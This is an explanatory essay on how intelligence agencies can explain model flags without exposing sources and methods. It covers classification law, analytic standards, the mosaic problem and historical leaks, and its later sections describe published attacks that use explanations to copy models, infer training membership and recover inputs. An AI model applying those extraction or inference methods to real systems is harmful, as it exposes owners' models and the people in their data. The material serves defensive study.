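# Explaining Model Outputs While Protecting Intelligence Sources and Methods

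## What a model's flag is, and the two duties that collide over it

Intelligence agencies collect more than their analysts can read or watch, so they use statistical models to pick out what a person should look at first. A model takes in data about ships, sites, people or messages and marks a few as worth attention. That mark is a flag, and it usually carries a score. An explanation is any account of why the model gave its output. A software tool may compute it, or a person or a second model may write it.

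In most fields, explaining a model's flag has few drawbacks beyond the work involved. In intelligence, an explanation can also expose the sources and methods behind the data, which are the people, sensors, access and techniques an agency uses to obtain and process intelligence. Someone who learns why a model flagged a factory may also learn how the agency observed it. If the factory's owners get that explanation, they can stop whatever gave them away.

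Readers still ask for explanations, with good reason. In *AI and Expertise*, the counterintelligence analyst William Martin (a pen name) describes intelligence as a delegation by decisionmakers of their "senses and sense-making". A policymaker cannot sit in on another government's deliberations, so she depends on people who have some way of finding out what happened there. When those people delegate part of the work to a model, the policymaker is two steps from the evidence.

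Four groups will want to know why a model raised a flag. Customers, meaning the policymakers, commanders and other officials who use intelligence, have to decide whether to act on it. Foreign partners may have supplied some of the data and may have to act on the result themselves. Courts become involved when a government uses a flag against somebody. Overseers, such as the committees of Congress, need to judge whether the model works and whether its use is lawful. The U.S. Code's *Responsibilities and authorities of the Director of National Intelligence* lists those to whom the Director, who heads the American intelligence agencies, must provide intelligence. It names the President, the heads of departments, senior commanders and both houses of Congress. It omits courts and foreign services, but its last item covers any other persons the Director considers appropriate.

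### How collected data becomes a flag

Engineers start with past cases the agency has already resolved, such as factories that turned out to make missile parts and factories that turned out to make cement. They describe each case by the same set of measurements, and training adjusts the weight on each measurement until the model's scores fit the known answers as closely as possible. For a new site, the model uses those weights to combine the same measurements into a score. The agency picks a threshold, and the model flags any site that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more missile-parts factories but also wastes more of the analysts' time on cement factories.

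A nuclear proliferation model's weak point is that it has few past cases to learn from. *Explainable AI* (2021), from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which does nonproliferation research for the US Department of Energy, discusses this problem. A retailer's model can draw on an enormous record of purchases, and a bad lawn-mower recommendation does little harm. Data on nuclear weapons development are sparse, and a wrong answer about a country's weapons is a much bigger problem. Mark Greaves, a scientist at the laboratory, concluded that a proliferation model must at least explain its conclusions so that people can check them and use their own expertise to correct for the gaps in its training.

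In an invented example, a model scores Site A as a suspected missile-parts plant. The model only adds up its four inputs.

| Input | Log-odds | Multiplies the odds by | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | -4.0 | (start) | 2% |
| Satellite heat readings | +1.6 | 5.0 | 8% |
| Truck traffic in commercial images | +1.2 | 3.3 | 23% |
| Phones of known engineers | +2.4 | 11.0 | 77% |
| A partner service's purchase records | +1.1 | 3.0 | 91% |

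Odds are the chance that something is so divided by the chance that it is not, so a probability of 91% is odds of about 10 to 1 in favor. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Zero means an even chance, positive numbers mean more likely than not, and negative numbers mean less likely than not. For a site with nothing remarkable about it, the model starts from a baseline of -4.0, or odds of about 55 to 1 against. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by some factor, which on the log scale means adding a number. The five numbers sum to 2.3, and 1/(1 + e^-2.3) converts that to a probability of 91%.

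Unlike the log-odds column, the last column of the table depends on the order of the rows. In the order shown, the phones raise the probability from 23% to 77%, a gain of 54 points. If they came last, they would raise it from 48% to 91%, a gain of 43 points. Their log-odds contribution is 2.4 either way, so it is the safer number to quote when somebody asks how much the phones mattered.

### What an explanation can contain

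A feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for the score. For site A, these shares are the log-odds column, because the model only adds. Most models do more than add. In a neural network, truck traffic might count for a lot at a hot site and for nothing at a cold one, so there is no single number to read off. One common solution is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. A tool brings the inputs in one at a time, records how much each one changes the score, repeats this for every possible order (24 of them for four inputs) and averages the results. The output looks like the column for site A, but each number is now an average of effects that can vary with the other inputs.

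A counterfactual explanation describes a small change in the input that would have changed the output. Without the engineers' phones, site A's total would drop to -0.1, a probability of 48%. Removing any other single input would leave the probability well above 50%, at 67% without the heat readings, 75% without the trucks, and 77% without the purchase records. So the shortest true counterfactual for site A, "without the phones, the odds would have been about even," mentions only the phones.

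Some explanations show the evidence itself. A tool can draw a box around the loading bay in a photograph, shade the part of the roof that gave the heat reading, or underline the entry in the purchase records that changed the score. This is often the quickest check for an analyst, who can see at a glance if the tool has mistaken a bus station for a loading bay. But it also shows the reader collected material.

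A tool can also explain a flag by showing similar past cases. It searches the training data for the sites that the model treats as most like site A and presents, say, three plants that the agency confirmed years ago. A reader who remembers those plants or can look them up in the old files can judge the likeness for herself, but anyone else gets only a list of names.

The newest kind of explanation is a paragraph of reasons written by a language model. It is the easiest kind to read and to tailor to an audience, but it also needs the most suspicion. A faithful explanation reports what drove the model's output, and a fluent paragraph may not do that. Suppose the language model receives the file on site A but not the weights behind its score. It could write a sensible paragraph about heat and trucks that mentions the phones only briefly, and every sentence might be true of the site. The paragraph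 would still explain the score wrongly, because the phones contributed twice as much as the trucks.

### Classification and the duty to protect

Classification sorts information by the harm that its release would do. The American rules are in the White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), or Executive Order 13526. The director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the system, still treated that order as the governing text in ISOO's *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026). Officials may mark information Confidential if they could reasonably expect its unauthorized disclosure to damage national security, Secret if they could expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they could expect exceptionally grave damage. They must also be able to identify or describe that damage. Intelligence sources and methods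 are among the eight kinds of information that can be classified. To see classified information, a person needs a clearance (an official finding of eligibility), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know that particular information, so a Top Secret clearance does not give access to every Top Secret file. Some intelligence is also held in compartments, which require separate permission. Under the U.S. Code's *Uniform procedures for classified information*, the Director of National Intelligence sets the standards for access to this "sensitive compartmented information". For exceptionally vulnerable secrets, a few senior officials can create a special access program with a deliberately short list of readers.

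Site A's four inputs could easily fall under four different sets of restrictions. Anyone can buy the commercial images. The phone data might be held in a compartment. The purchase records belong to another government, and under the White House order officials must presume that unauthorized disclosure of foreign government information causes damage. The model combines the inputs into one number, and an explanation of that number separates them again.

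Congress has left most of this system to the president. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, Lauren Harper names nuclear weapons information, which has its own statute, as the most notable exception. The duty to protect sources and methods is also statutory and dates from the National Security Act of 1947. It now makes the Director of National Intelligence "responsible for protecting intelligence sources and methods from unauthorized disclosure", in the wording of the U.S. Code's *Protection of nature of Agency's functions*. Older rulings and guidance cite the duty as 50 U.S.C. 3024(i), but it became 3024(h) in December 2025, when Congress deleted an unrelated subsection.

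The U.S. Supreme Court's *CIA v. Sims* (1985) is the leading case on how far the duty reaches. In 1977 John Sims, an attorney, and Sidney Wolfe, a physician, filed a Freedom of Information Act request about MKULTRA, the CIA's research program on brainwashing and interrogation. The agency released the grant proposals and contracts but withheld the names of 21 institutions and of the individual researchers, who numbered at least 185. An appeals court limited protection to sources who provided the kind of information the CIA could not reasonably expect to get without guaranteeing confidentiality. The Supreme Court found this far too narrow. In an opinion that seven of the nine justices joined, it held that the statute covers every source that provides information the agency needs for its foreign intelligence work, including sources open to the public.

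That last part matters for models because they often run on public data. The Court gave the example of a magazine subscription. If outsiders learned that the CIA subscribed to an obscure Eastern European technical journal, the journal might lose its value as a source. The trucks at site A are similar. Anyone can buy the images, but the public doesn't know that an agency counts trucks in them at this site. The Court also accepted that harmless-looking details can be revealing when combined, since a well-informed observer who learned which university did the research could often work out which researcher did it. It added that "the mere explanation of why information must be withheld" could conceivably be useful to a foreign service. Executive Order 13526 allows for the same risk. An official who classifies a document must state a concise reason on it, but may omit the reason if it would itself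 reveal something classified.

*Sims* concerned what members of the public could demand, so it offers little guidance on what a judge or a customer with a clearance ought to see. It also gave the Director the power to withhold information, but not an obligation to withhold everything. The U.S. Supreme Court pointed out that a government may deliberately release information to "send a message" to allies or adversaries, and that the statute targets *unauthorized* disclosure. An agency that explains a flag through the proper channels has not breached the statute.

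The executive order also limits classification. Officials who have significant doubt about whether to classify something must leave it unclassified, and they may not classify information to hide error or avoid embarrassment. An explanation therefore can't be classified just because it shows that a model performs badly. Harper doubts that these limits hold in practice. She describes classification decisions as mostly subjective and reports that the CIA fairly often overrules the State Department after State has approved a document for release.

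### The duty to show the basis of a judgment

The opposite duty, which concerns the quality of analysis, is in the subsection just before the one on protecting sources and methods. Congress strengthened both in a single act in December 2022. The Director previously had to encourage sound analytic tradecraft and must now "require" it. The act also added a duty to "establish and enforce policies to protect" sources and methods.

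The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets out its detailed rules for analysts in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive known as ICD 203. According to ODNI's public page *IC Analytic Standards*, the standards date from 2007 and the Director reapproved them in June 2023. They apply to every analytic product of the American intelligence agencies and include nine rules of tradecraft. An analyst who rests a judgment on a model's score is using a methodology, and the data that went into the score are sources, so ICD 203 applies to both even though it was not written with models in mind. A later directive, ICD 505, deals with artificial intelligence.

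The first of the nine rules causes the trouble. Analysts should identify the sources and methodologies behind a judgment and describe what affects their quality. They do this with source descriptors, which are short statements of a source's reliability and access that don't identify it. The factors ODNI lists include a source's access, motivation and possible bias, the age of the information, whether someone may have planted it, and "technical elements of collection". Under the sixth rule, relevant intelligence and coherent reasoning must support every judgment. Under the third, analysts should separate the underlying information from their own assumptions and, where appropriate, name indicators that would change the judgment if detected, which is close to giving a counterfactual.

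Another rule governs how the analyst puts the 91% into words. On ODNI's scale, anything from 80% to 95% is "very likely". Her confidence in the basis for that figure is a separate judgment, which she may not state in the same sentence as the likelihood. A model trained on very few confirmed missile plants can still give site A 91%, and the analyst could then properly report "very likely" in one sentence and low confidence in the next.

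### One sentence under both duties

Suppose the analyst writes, "Site A is very likely a missile-parts plant, chiefly because phones belonging to known missile engineers are regularly there." This is good tradecraft because the likelihood term is correct, the sentence identifies the kind of source that matters most, and the reason supports the judgment. It also represents the model accurately, since the phones carry the largest weight in it. But a reader can infer from it that the agency knows who some of the engineers are, can connect particular phones to them, and can place those phones at site A. If the sentence goes to someone without access to that information, the analyst exposes a source by showing the basis of her judgment. The same sentence would not be a breach in a report that stays inside the right compartment.

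She could write instead that "a model drawing on multiple sources indicates that site A is very likely a missile-parts plant." This gives away much less, but the reader can check almost nothing, including whether the sources are four independent ones or four copies of the same rumor. The source descriptor and the tearline, the sanitized part of a report that may go to readers with less access, fall between these two sentences in how much they disclose. ICD 203 leaves some room for them, since agencies are to apply its standards in a way that suits the product's sources and customers.

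Cutting the sensitive reasons but keeping the conclusion can leave a conclusion that the remaining reasons don't support. Suppose the analyst decides she can share only the heat readings and the trucks with a wider readership, so she reports those two reasons and leaves "very likely" at the top of the page. In the model, heat and trucks alone bring site A to 23%, which is "unlikely" on ODNI's scale.

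## Working out what a stated reason reveals about collection

An analyst who has to cut reasons from a report needs to know what each one would give away. She can find out by reading her draft as the owner of site A would if it reached him. He already knows that he makes missile parts, so he would read the report to learn how the agency found out.

### Reading a draft as an adversary

Suppose a report that goes out on Thursday contains the draft reason "Phones belonging to known missile engineers have been at site A on most weekdays since January, most recently on Tuesday". The analyst asks four questions about it.

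The owner can work out what sensor or access someone would need to write this reason. To follow phones, an agency needs data from a phone network, an app that records locations, the phones themselves or a receiver near the site, and the owner can check all of these. Because the reason uses the word "known", he can also check how the agency matched names to phones. It may have used a stolen staff list or an informant.

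The stated reason also indicates how precise and how recent the data must be. To place a phone at site A rather than in the village next door, the agency may need to locate it to within a few hundred meters, which would rule out coarser network records. Only two days passed between the last sighting and the report, so the agency isn't buying its data in monthly batches.

A stated reason can reveal which places and people the source covers, even if the analyst named nobody. The site's owner can check his gate register. If only six of the program's 40 engineers came to the site on most weekdays since January, he has six phones to examine.

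He can also learn from what the draft leaves out. The sightings start in January, so he will ask what changed then, such as a new phone contract. The draft doesn't mention what the engineers talked about, so perhaps the agency can follow the phones but can't listen to them. If he also gets a report on his second plant that mentions heat and trucks but no phones, he may decide to move the sensitive work there.

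Public debate can expose gaps in the same way. In 1987 Congress and the White House were discussing whether the United States could verify a treaty on intermediate-range nuclear weapons. Lieutenant General William Odom, director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the country, complained that the discussion revealed the limits of what his agency could detect. "The more enlightened the verification debate, the weaker my capability becomes," he told reporters, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Chief of the US's top-secret listening post says leaks have harmed security*.

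The analyst can use the answers to see what to change. "Engineers from the missile program have worked at site A this year" leaves out the phones, the weekdays and the Tuesday. The owner could now suspect an informant, a travel record or a photograph just as easily. But her customer also loses those details and can no longer tell whether the judgment rests on a location record from this week or on one man's gossip from the spring.

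### The mosaic problem

Even if every sentence in each report passes this test, someone who combines the reports can still learn something sensitive. The Supreme Court recognized this mosaic problem in *Sims*.

Suppose four reports on site A, written for four different customers, each mention the date of a heat reading: March 3, March 11, March 19 and April 4. The site's owner would learn little from any single date, but the gaps of 8, 8 and 16 days suggest that the satellite can observe the site every eight days. Three gaps are weak evidence, though a dozen that fit the pattern would settle it. If the pattern holds, the owner would expect the next reading on April 12 and could leave his furnaces cold that day.

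The reviewer of the fourth report probably hasn't seen the other three, and she can't know everything else a reader might have, including public data. The rules on secrecy allow for this through classification by compilation, which lets officials classify a collection of items that they would release singly. But a reviewer could use this mosaic argument to withhold everything, because any fact might be the missing piece of some picture. The argument is much more convincing when she can name the other pieces and say what they would show together, as with the four dates.

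### Comparing site A with site B

Scores can combine in this way too. Site B has the same heat readings, truck traffic and purchase records as site A but no phone evidence. Its log-odds are -0.1 and its score is 48%, the same as site A's would be without the phone evidence. The agency sends the same reader a report on each site. To avoid revealing the phone evidence, both reports give only heat, trucks and purchase records as reasons. Either report would be safe alone, but a reader who has both sees identical reasons with scores of 91% and 48% and can infer that the agency left out something that accounts for the difference.

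The reader can calculate how strong the missing evidence is. A score of 91% means odds of about 10.1 to 1, and 48% means odds of about 0.92 to 1. Dividing the first by the second gives about 11, the factor by which the phone evidence multiplies the odds in the model. The reader doesn't know that the evidence is about phones, but does know that it is strong and that the agency has it for A and not for B. Most likely the source covers A but not B. It could also have covered B and found nothing there, but the owner can rule that out if he knows that engineers carry their phones at B too.

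The sum is this simple because the model only adds and the stated reasons are equally strong at both sites. In a real report, "truck traffic" might mean ten trucks at one site and fifty at the other. A reader with dozens of reports could still estimate the weights statistically, and attacks on computed explanations automate similar estimates.

An agency could try to make the comparison harder by giving less exact scores, or none. The last column below shows what a reader could still work out about the withheld evidence.

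| What the reports give | Site A | Site B | Withheld evidence multiplied A's odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | 91% | 48% | about 11 |
| Scores rounded to the nearest ten | 90% | 50% | 5 to 23 |
| Bands (ODNI's likelihood terms) | very likely | roughly even chance | 3 to 23 |
| No scores, both sites flagged | flagged | flagged | unknown |

Rounding the model's percentages removes almost no useful information, because a model with so few past cases isn't reliable to the nearest percent. It also gives the hidden source almost no protection, because the reader is less sure how strong the source is but just as sure that it exists.

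Bands have the same weakness unless both sites fall into the same band. A band wide enough to hold 48% and 91% would hide the phone evidence, but the customer could not tell a roughly even chance from a near certainty. Narrower bands protect pairs of sites whose scores are already close, where the withheld evidence made little difference.

Leaving out the scores stops the comparison but makes the report less useful to the customer. With the scores, a customer who can send an inspection team to only one site picks A and has a 91% chance of finding a missile-parts plant, if the model is right. Without them, the customer has to guess, and the chance falls to roughly 70%, the average for the two sites. The protection also fails if the agency's threshold falls between the two scores. If the threshold is 60%, the model flags A and not B. The owner of both plants knows that their heat, trucks and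 purchases are alike, so he can make the same comparison from the flags alone.

### The photograph of the Iranian launch pad

On August 29, 2019, an Iranian Safir rocket exploded on its launch pad near Semnan. The next day President Trump tweeted a strikingly sharp picture of the wreckage and wished Iran luck in finding out what had happened. The picture was a photograph of a sheet of paper, with glare from a light in the middle. In *Trump tweeted an image from a spy satellite, declassified document shows*, Brumfiel (2022) traced it to a briefing slide from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces intelligence from satellite and aerial pictures. Part of the tweet repeated the slide's classified caption word for word.

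Hobbyists soon showed that a satellite had taken the picture, although some experts thought at first that only a drone or a spy plane could have taken such a clear one. The hobbyists watch satellites through backyard telescopes and keep a shared database of orbits, including those of classified satellites. Boise State Public Radio's *Amateurs Identify U.S. Spy Satellite Behind President Trump's Tweet* (2019) credits Michael Thompson, a graduate student at Purdue University, as one of the first to point to USA 224. The United States launched it in 2011, and most observers believe it belongs to the KH-11 series, the country's best optical spy satellites. Thompson found that it had passed over the space center shortly after the accident.

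Marco Langbroek, a Dutch satellite tracker, then worked out where the camera had been and published the steps in SatTrackCam's *Image from Trump tweet identified as imagery by USA 224* (2019). The circular launch pad looks like an ellipse when seen from an angle, and the ratio of the ellipse's short axis to its long axis is the sine of the camera's angle above the horizon. In the photograph the ratio was about 0.72, which gives 46 degrees. Langbroek used amateur observations two and a half days old to get the orbit of USA 224, and calculated that the satellite was at this angle at 9:44:21 universal time, when it was south of the pad and 385 kilometers away. The photograph looks north, which is consistent with that position.

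Langbroek checked the time with shadows. The shadow of a mast beside the pad pointed almost exactly at an access road, so he could measure its direction on Google Earth. The sun is opposite a shadow, and solar tables put it there at 9:46, two minutes later than his first answer. The difference is within the method's error, since the sun's direction changed by less than one degree in that time. His simulation of the satellite's view also closely matched the photograph. A reader objected that the person photographing the paper might have tilted the phone, which would also make a circle look squashed. Langbroek replied that people usually hold a camera square to a page, and that a real tilt would have left part of the picture less sharp.

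Learning the satellite's resolution was probably more useful to Iran than learning its name. Observers already thought that a KH-11 has a mirror 2.4 meters across. In theory, the finest detail such a mirror can separate is roughly 1.22 × wavelength × distance / diameter, or about 10 centimeters for green light at 385 kilometers. But a satellite looks through moving air while traveling at several kilometers a second, and outsiders couldn't be sure how much detail it lost until the photograph let them check. Hackaday's *Open Source Intel Helps Reveal US Spy Sat Capabilities* (2019) put the resolution at 10 centimeters per pixel or better. For comparison, Spaceflight Now's *Surveillance photos reveal apparent explosion on Iranian launch pad* gives 46 centimeters as the best resolution that WorldView-2, a commercial satellite, could achieve when it photographed the same wreckage. Melissa Hanham,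 an expert on satellite imagery, told Boise State Public Radio that she expected adversaries to study the picture for clues to the sensor and to the processing that sharpens its images.

This is a real example of the mosaic problem. Anyone could look up the orbit, the road and the position of the sun, and the photograph connected them. Somebody had tried to protect the photograph by putting a black box over its upper left corner. Langbroek thinks the box probably hid the time and the satellite's identity and position, all of which he recovered from the rest of the picture.

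The release added very little as an explanation. Michael Elleman of the International Institute for Strategic Studies said in SpaceNews that it revealed nothing about the failure that he couldn't already see in commercial images. Robert Cardillo, who ran the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency until early 2019, told Brumfiel that when officials wanted to publish a classified picture, he often suggested a lower-resolution commercial one instead. In this case, a commercial image would have made the same point about the rocket without revealing anything about the satellite.

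### The Libyan messages of 1986

In the early hours of April 5, 1986, a bomb killed American soldiers and a Turkish woman at La Belle, a discotheque in West Berlin. The United States had intercepted and decrypted messages between Tripoli and the Libyan embassy in East Berlin, and on April 14 it bombed Libya in retaliation. President Reagan explained the strike on television that night. He said that Tripoli had sent orders on March 25 for an attack, and that the embassy had reported on April 4 that it would happen the next morning and afterwards reported "great success". He called the evidence direct, precise and irrefutable.

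An internal NSA history, which the National Archives has published with some passages blacked out, is scathing about this. It says of the information, "It could only have been SIGINT", meaning intercepted signals. The speech gave dates, both ends of the exchange and the gist of three messages, so it was obvious to Libya that its messages had been intercepted. Four days later, according to the same history, Tripoli told its posts abroad to stop sending messages in cipher.

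A vaguer disclosure about the same plot had a different result. On March 27, before the bombing, the State Department warned the East German envoy in Washington that Libyans were planning an attack in West Berlin. Files of the Stasi, the East German secret police, later showed that the East Germans concluded from this warning that the Americans had an agent in the planning group. American officials have since said that there was no human source. The warning described the threat but not how the Americans had learned of it, and the East Germans guessed wrong. Their mistake protected the intercepts, but it could have endangered any plotter they suspected of being the agent.

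Tripoli's order is better evidence of harm than most such cases offer, but what caused it and how much damage it did are less clear. Before the president spoke, an April 7 article in U.S. News and World Report had indicated that the United States was reading Libya's messages, and the Financial Times made a similar claim the day before Tripoli's order. Odom said in 1987 that news reports had caused "just deadly losses" in electronic coverage of Libya, but the Los Angeles Times' *Harmful News Leaks Cited* reports that he refused to elaborate and told reporters they would have to take his word for it.

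The speech also endangered a larger operation, though the damage came slowly. Libya bought cipher machines from Crypto AG, a Swiss company that the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned. Iran also used the company's machines and knew that Libya did. According to The News International's *The intelligence coup of the century*, Iran grew more worried about its own equipment after Reagan's speech but didn't act on the suspicion for six years. Crypto Museum's *The Hans Bühler Affair* adds that Iranian officials questioned the company's salesman about the disco affair, yet Iran remained one of its most loyal customers.

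Reagan sent envoys to European capitals to describe the intercepts privately to heads of government. Voters at home and in Europe couldn't get that briefing, and a president who bombs another country owes them some explanation. But he could have told them that Libya had ordered the attack without listing the messages by date.

### Whether agencies overstate the harm

Critics of secrecy can point out that in case after case, officials are sure of the damage but don't show it. In December 2005 the New York Times revealed that the NSA had been wiretapping without warrants, after White House officials had warned its editors of grave consequences. The Intercept's *NSA Started Investigating New York Times Original Warrantless Wiretapping Story* (2015) describes a damage assessment in which the agency concluded that the information could lead terrorists to try to evade detection, but gave no specific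 example of an investigation that had suffered.

Agencies also tend to protect too much after a disclosure alarms them. After the Libyan disclosures, the NSA created a new compartment called Spectre for its reports on terrorism. These reports could be sent only on paper and only to named readers. According to the history in the National Archives, the State Department and the National Security Council staff were very unhappy with the compartment because it was slow and included reports that didn't seem sensitive. The NSA had to remove some kinds of report from it and eventually set up a special fax line for the rest.

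The Iranian photograph divided officials just as sharply. In Yahoo News' *More than two years after Trump tweeted a classified image of Iran* (2021), a former senior official of the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs the spy satellites, put the damage in the "billions". A former White House official said the picture was not among the most sensitive secrets. The White House official remembered it as Secret, and the NRO official remembered it as Top Secret with a codeword. A former senior intelligence official complained that the NRO treats the release of any satellite image as a big deal. These disagreements fit Lauren Harper's description of classification decisions as mostly subjective, although anonymous former officials defending their own side are not the most reliable sources.

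Still, a lack of examples is weaker evidence than it looks. If Iran has learned to hide something from a satellite, the agency doesn't see what it is missing and can't count it. The NRO official described to Yahoo News a loss of confidence that the satellites would pick up what they once had. And an agency that published a list of the sources it had lost would confirm each of them. Jeffrey Lewis, who studies satellite imagery and generally favors more openness, thinks the photograph helps countries deceive the satellites. He also says Iran has since made its launches harder to analyze from above, but he attributes this to both the photograph and public scrutiny by analysts like himself, and calls the causes "hard to disentangle".

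Outsiders therefore can't check most claims of harm, and a reviewer shouldn't accept or dismiss them wholesale. She can instead ask whoever wants to withhold a reason to write down what new information a reader would infer from it and what the reader could then do about it. The case for withholding "USA 224 passes over Semnan" fails that test because hobbyists publish the satellite's orbit. The case for withholding "USA 224 can resolve 10 centimeters" would have passed in early August 2019 but would have been much harder to defend in September.

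For site A, the model's counterfactuals help answer the second half of the question. If the owner learns that the agency counts his trucks, he can send them at night, but that still leaves the score at 75%. If he learns about the phones, he can tell his engineers to leave them at home, and the model no longer favors either answer. He would probably give the same order at his other plants, so naming the phones harms collection more than the figures for one site suggest.

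## Working out what an explanation reveals about the model and its training data

The owner of site A might also want a copy of the model. With one, he could try changes to a description of his plant, unseen by the agency, until the score fell below the agency's threshold, and then make the cheapest of those changes at the real plant. A foreign intelligence service might have other aims, such as learning which factories the agency used as past cases or what it had measured at a particular site.

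Researchers have used explanations to attack models in three ways. Model extraction builds a working copy of a model from its answers or explanations. Membership inference works out whether a given record was in the training data. The third attack reconstructs the inputs behind a single answer. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) compared 25 studies of these attacks in *SoK*, most of them on models that classify tables or images. They found that no kind of explanation is always unsafe and no defense always works. The risk depends on what the explanation contains, how the attacker gets it, and what the attacker wants and already knows.

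### Copying a model from its gradients

The model that flagged site A multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the weight for trucks is 0.03 and site A gets 40 more trucks a week than an ordinary site. That produces the +1.2 for truck traffic in its log-odds. Many explanation tools compute a gradient, which lists how much the score changes per unit increase in each input. In this model, an extra truck adds 0.03 at any site, and an extra phone adds, say, 0.4. The gradient is therefore the list of weights, so an attacker who gets it for one site has the weights the model uses for every site.

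If the tool reports changes in probability, he needs one more step. At site A, where the score p is 91%, an extra truck raises the probability by about 0.0025. He divides that by p(1 - p), which is about 0.08, and gets 0.03 again.

Many neural networks behave like a patchwork of linear models. Each hidden unit is either on or off, and the gradient stays the same until a change in the input switches one of them. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, used this to recover a two-layer network exactly. Their method finds where a unit switches by searching along a straight line through the possible inputs, repeatedly halving the stretch in which the gradient changes. The difference between the gradients on either side of the switch gives that unit's weights, apart from their sign, which a later step recovers. The number of queries depends on the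 number of hidden units, not the number of inputs.

They also tried a cruder method on networks that read handwritten digits. They trained a copy to match the original's answers and gradients, then measured its accuracy on 10,000 new images. For a small convolutional network, a standard design for images, the copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries. A copy trained on answers alone needed 1,000 queries to do the same.

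That comparison slightly overstates the attack's advantage, because one gradient contains a number for every pixel. The advantage was also smaller on two larger networks that classify color photographs, where gradients cut the number of queries needed by a factor of only about ten. These network results date from 2018, and the networks are tiny by today's standards. The result for linear models still holds because it follows from algebra.

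### What a counterfactual shows about the boundary

A counterfactual describes a nearby case with a different result. The nearest such case lies on the model's decision boundary, which separates the sites it flags from the sites it doesn't. A counterfactual can therefore reveal where part of that boundary is, even though it looks less revealing than a gradient.

A model with two inputs might flag a site when 3x + 4y is at least 4. A site at x = 2, y = 2 scores 14, and the nearest point on the boundary is x = 0.8, y = 0.4. Moving there lowers x by 1.2 and y by 1.6, a ratio of 3 to 4, which is also the ratio of the weights. The ratios match because the shortest path to a straight line meets it at a right angle, and that direction depends only on the weights. The boundary point fixes the line's position, so the attacker now knows the whole boundary.

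Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* that one exact counterfactual is enough to extract a linear model with any number of inputs, provided the tool measures distance in this straight-line way or another smooth one. If the tool instead minimizes the total size of the changes to the separate inputs, it will usually alter only the input with the largest weight, here by lowering y from 2 to -0.5. The attacker then learns one point on the boundary and which input weighs most, but not the ratio of the weights. He may need one more counterfactual than there are inputs, or five for a model like site A's.

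Counterfactuals in written reports are usually of this narrower kind. The sentence "Without the phones, the odds would have been about even" names one input. It is little help to someone copying the model, but it is more damaging to the people who collect phone data than any other sentence in the file.

Many tools return a counterfactual slightly beyond the boundary instead of on it, but this hardly slows an attacker. *DualCF* (Wang, Qian and Miao, 2022) describes an attack that requests a counterfactual and then the counterfactual of that counterfactual, which falls back on the original side. One such pair was enough to build a copy of a linear model that agreed with it in every case. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) shows how to make an exact copy of a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no splits. The attack requests the nearest counterfactual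 inside a box of possible inputs, cuts the box at that point and repeats this in each half until no box contains a change of answer. It needs a service that will find the truly nearest counterfactual inside any box the attacker names, which an agency has no reason to offer.

### Finding out which cases the agency trained on

Training tends to push the decision boundary away from the training cases. The model's predictions for those cases are then very confident, and small changes to the inputs barely move the score, so the numbers in their gradients tend to be small. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, used this to test whether a case had been in the training data. They calculated the variance of the numbers in its explanation and guessed that it had been if the variance was below a cutoff.

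The researchers ran 100 attacks on each dataset. Half of the cases in each attack came from the training data, so random guessing would have been right half the time. The attacks worked on shopping records and Texas hospital stays, where the models had overfit their training data. The shopping model was right about every training case but only 75% of new ones. The attacks did no better than random guessing on census records and diabetic patients' records, where the models took fewer inputs and did about as well on new cases as on training cases. They also failed on photographs, because the gradients vary too much from one picture to the next.

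If a government discovers that one of its factories is in an agency's training data, it learns that the agency investigated the factory and reached a conclusion about it. A model with four inputs probably reveals little about which cases it was trained on. But a real proliferation model might have hundreds of inputs and only a few dozen past cases, and it could easily fit those cases too closely.

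Even so, the attacker would struggle to pick out a factory from a long list. One attack that Oksuz and colleagues describe used the distance to the nearest counterfactual to identify 5.13% of the training records, while wrongly flagging 1% of the other records. If a government used this attack to test 1,000 factories, of which 20 were in the training data, it could expect about one correct match and ten false ones. The method would be far more useful on a short list of factories that the government already had reason to worry about.

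An explanation that shows past cases reveals training data directly, so an attacker doesn't have to infer it. Shokri and colleagues attacked a tool that names the training records with the most influence on each answer. By choosing their queries carefully, they recovered almost the entire dataset when the records had many inputs. Unusual records were the most exposed, which matters to an agency because its most unusual cases may well be its most sensitive.

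### Recovering the measurements behind a flag

In an additive model, an input's share of the score is its weight multiplied by its measurement, so anyone who knows two of these numbers can calculate the third. The owner of site A knows how many trucks he uses, so if a report gives the trucks' share as 1.2, he can work out their weight. A partner's analyst who knows the weights can work out the measurements. If each phone adds 0.4, a share of 2.4 means that the agency was following six phones.

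Deleting the phones from the list does not hide their share from a reader who knows the score, the baseline and the other shares, because the shares add up to the difference between the site's score and the baseline. Suppose a report gives a score of 91%, or log-odds of 2.3, and shares of 1.6, 1.2 and 1.1 for the other three inputs. A reader who knows that the baseline is -4.0 can work out that all the shares should add up to 6.3. The three listed add up to 3.9, so the missing share is 2.4. Unlike the comparison with site B, this calculation takes only one report.

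Shapley values for more complicated models don't allow such simple subtraction, but an attacker can train a second model to infer the inputs from them. Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022), in *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values*, did this with explanation tools from Google, Microsoft and IBM. They submitted 100 cases of their own, trained the second model on the results, and then applied it to explanations of other people's cases. When their own cases were similar to the targets, the inputs they recovered were off by 10% on average. An attacker without similar data could still recover at least 30% of the inputs, with an average error of 14%.

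They could recover data even about people who were not in the training set. Oksuz and colleagues report that important inputs were also generally easier to recover than unimportant ones. This is a problem for site A, where the input with the largest share most needs protection. Their review also covers an attack by Duddu and Boutet that inferred people's race or sex from explanations of models that had never received either. The attack worked because other inputs were correlated with race and sex. Similarly, removing a sensitive input from a model may leave traces of it in the shares of the remaining inputs.

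### How much an explanation adds to the score

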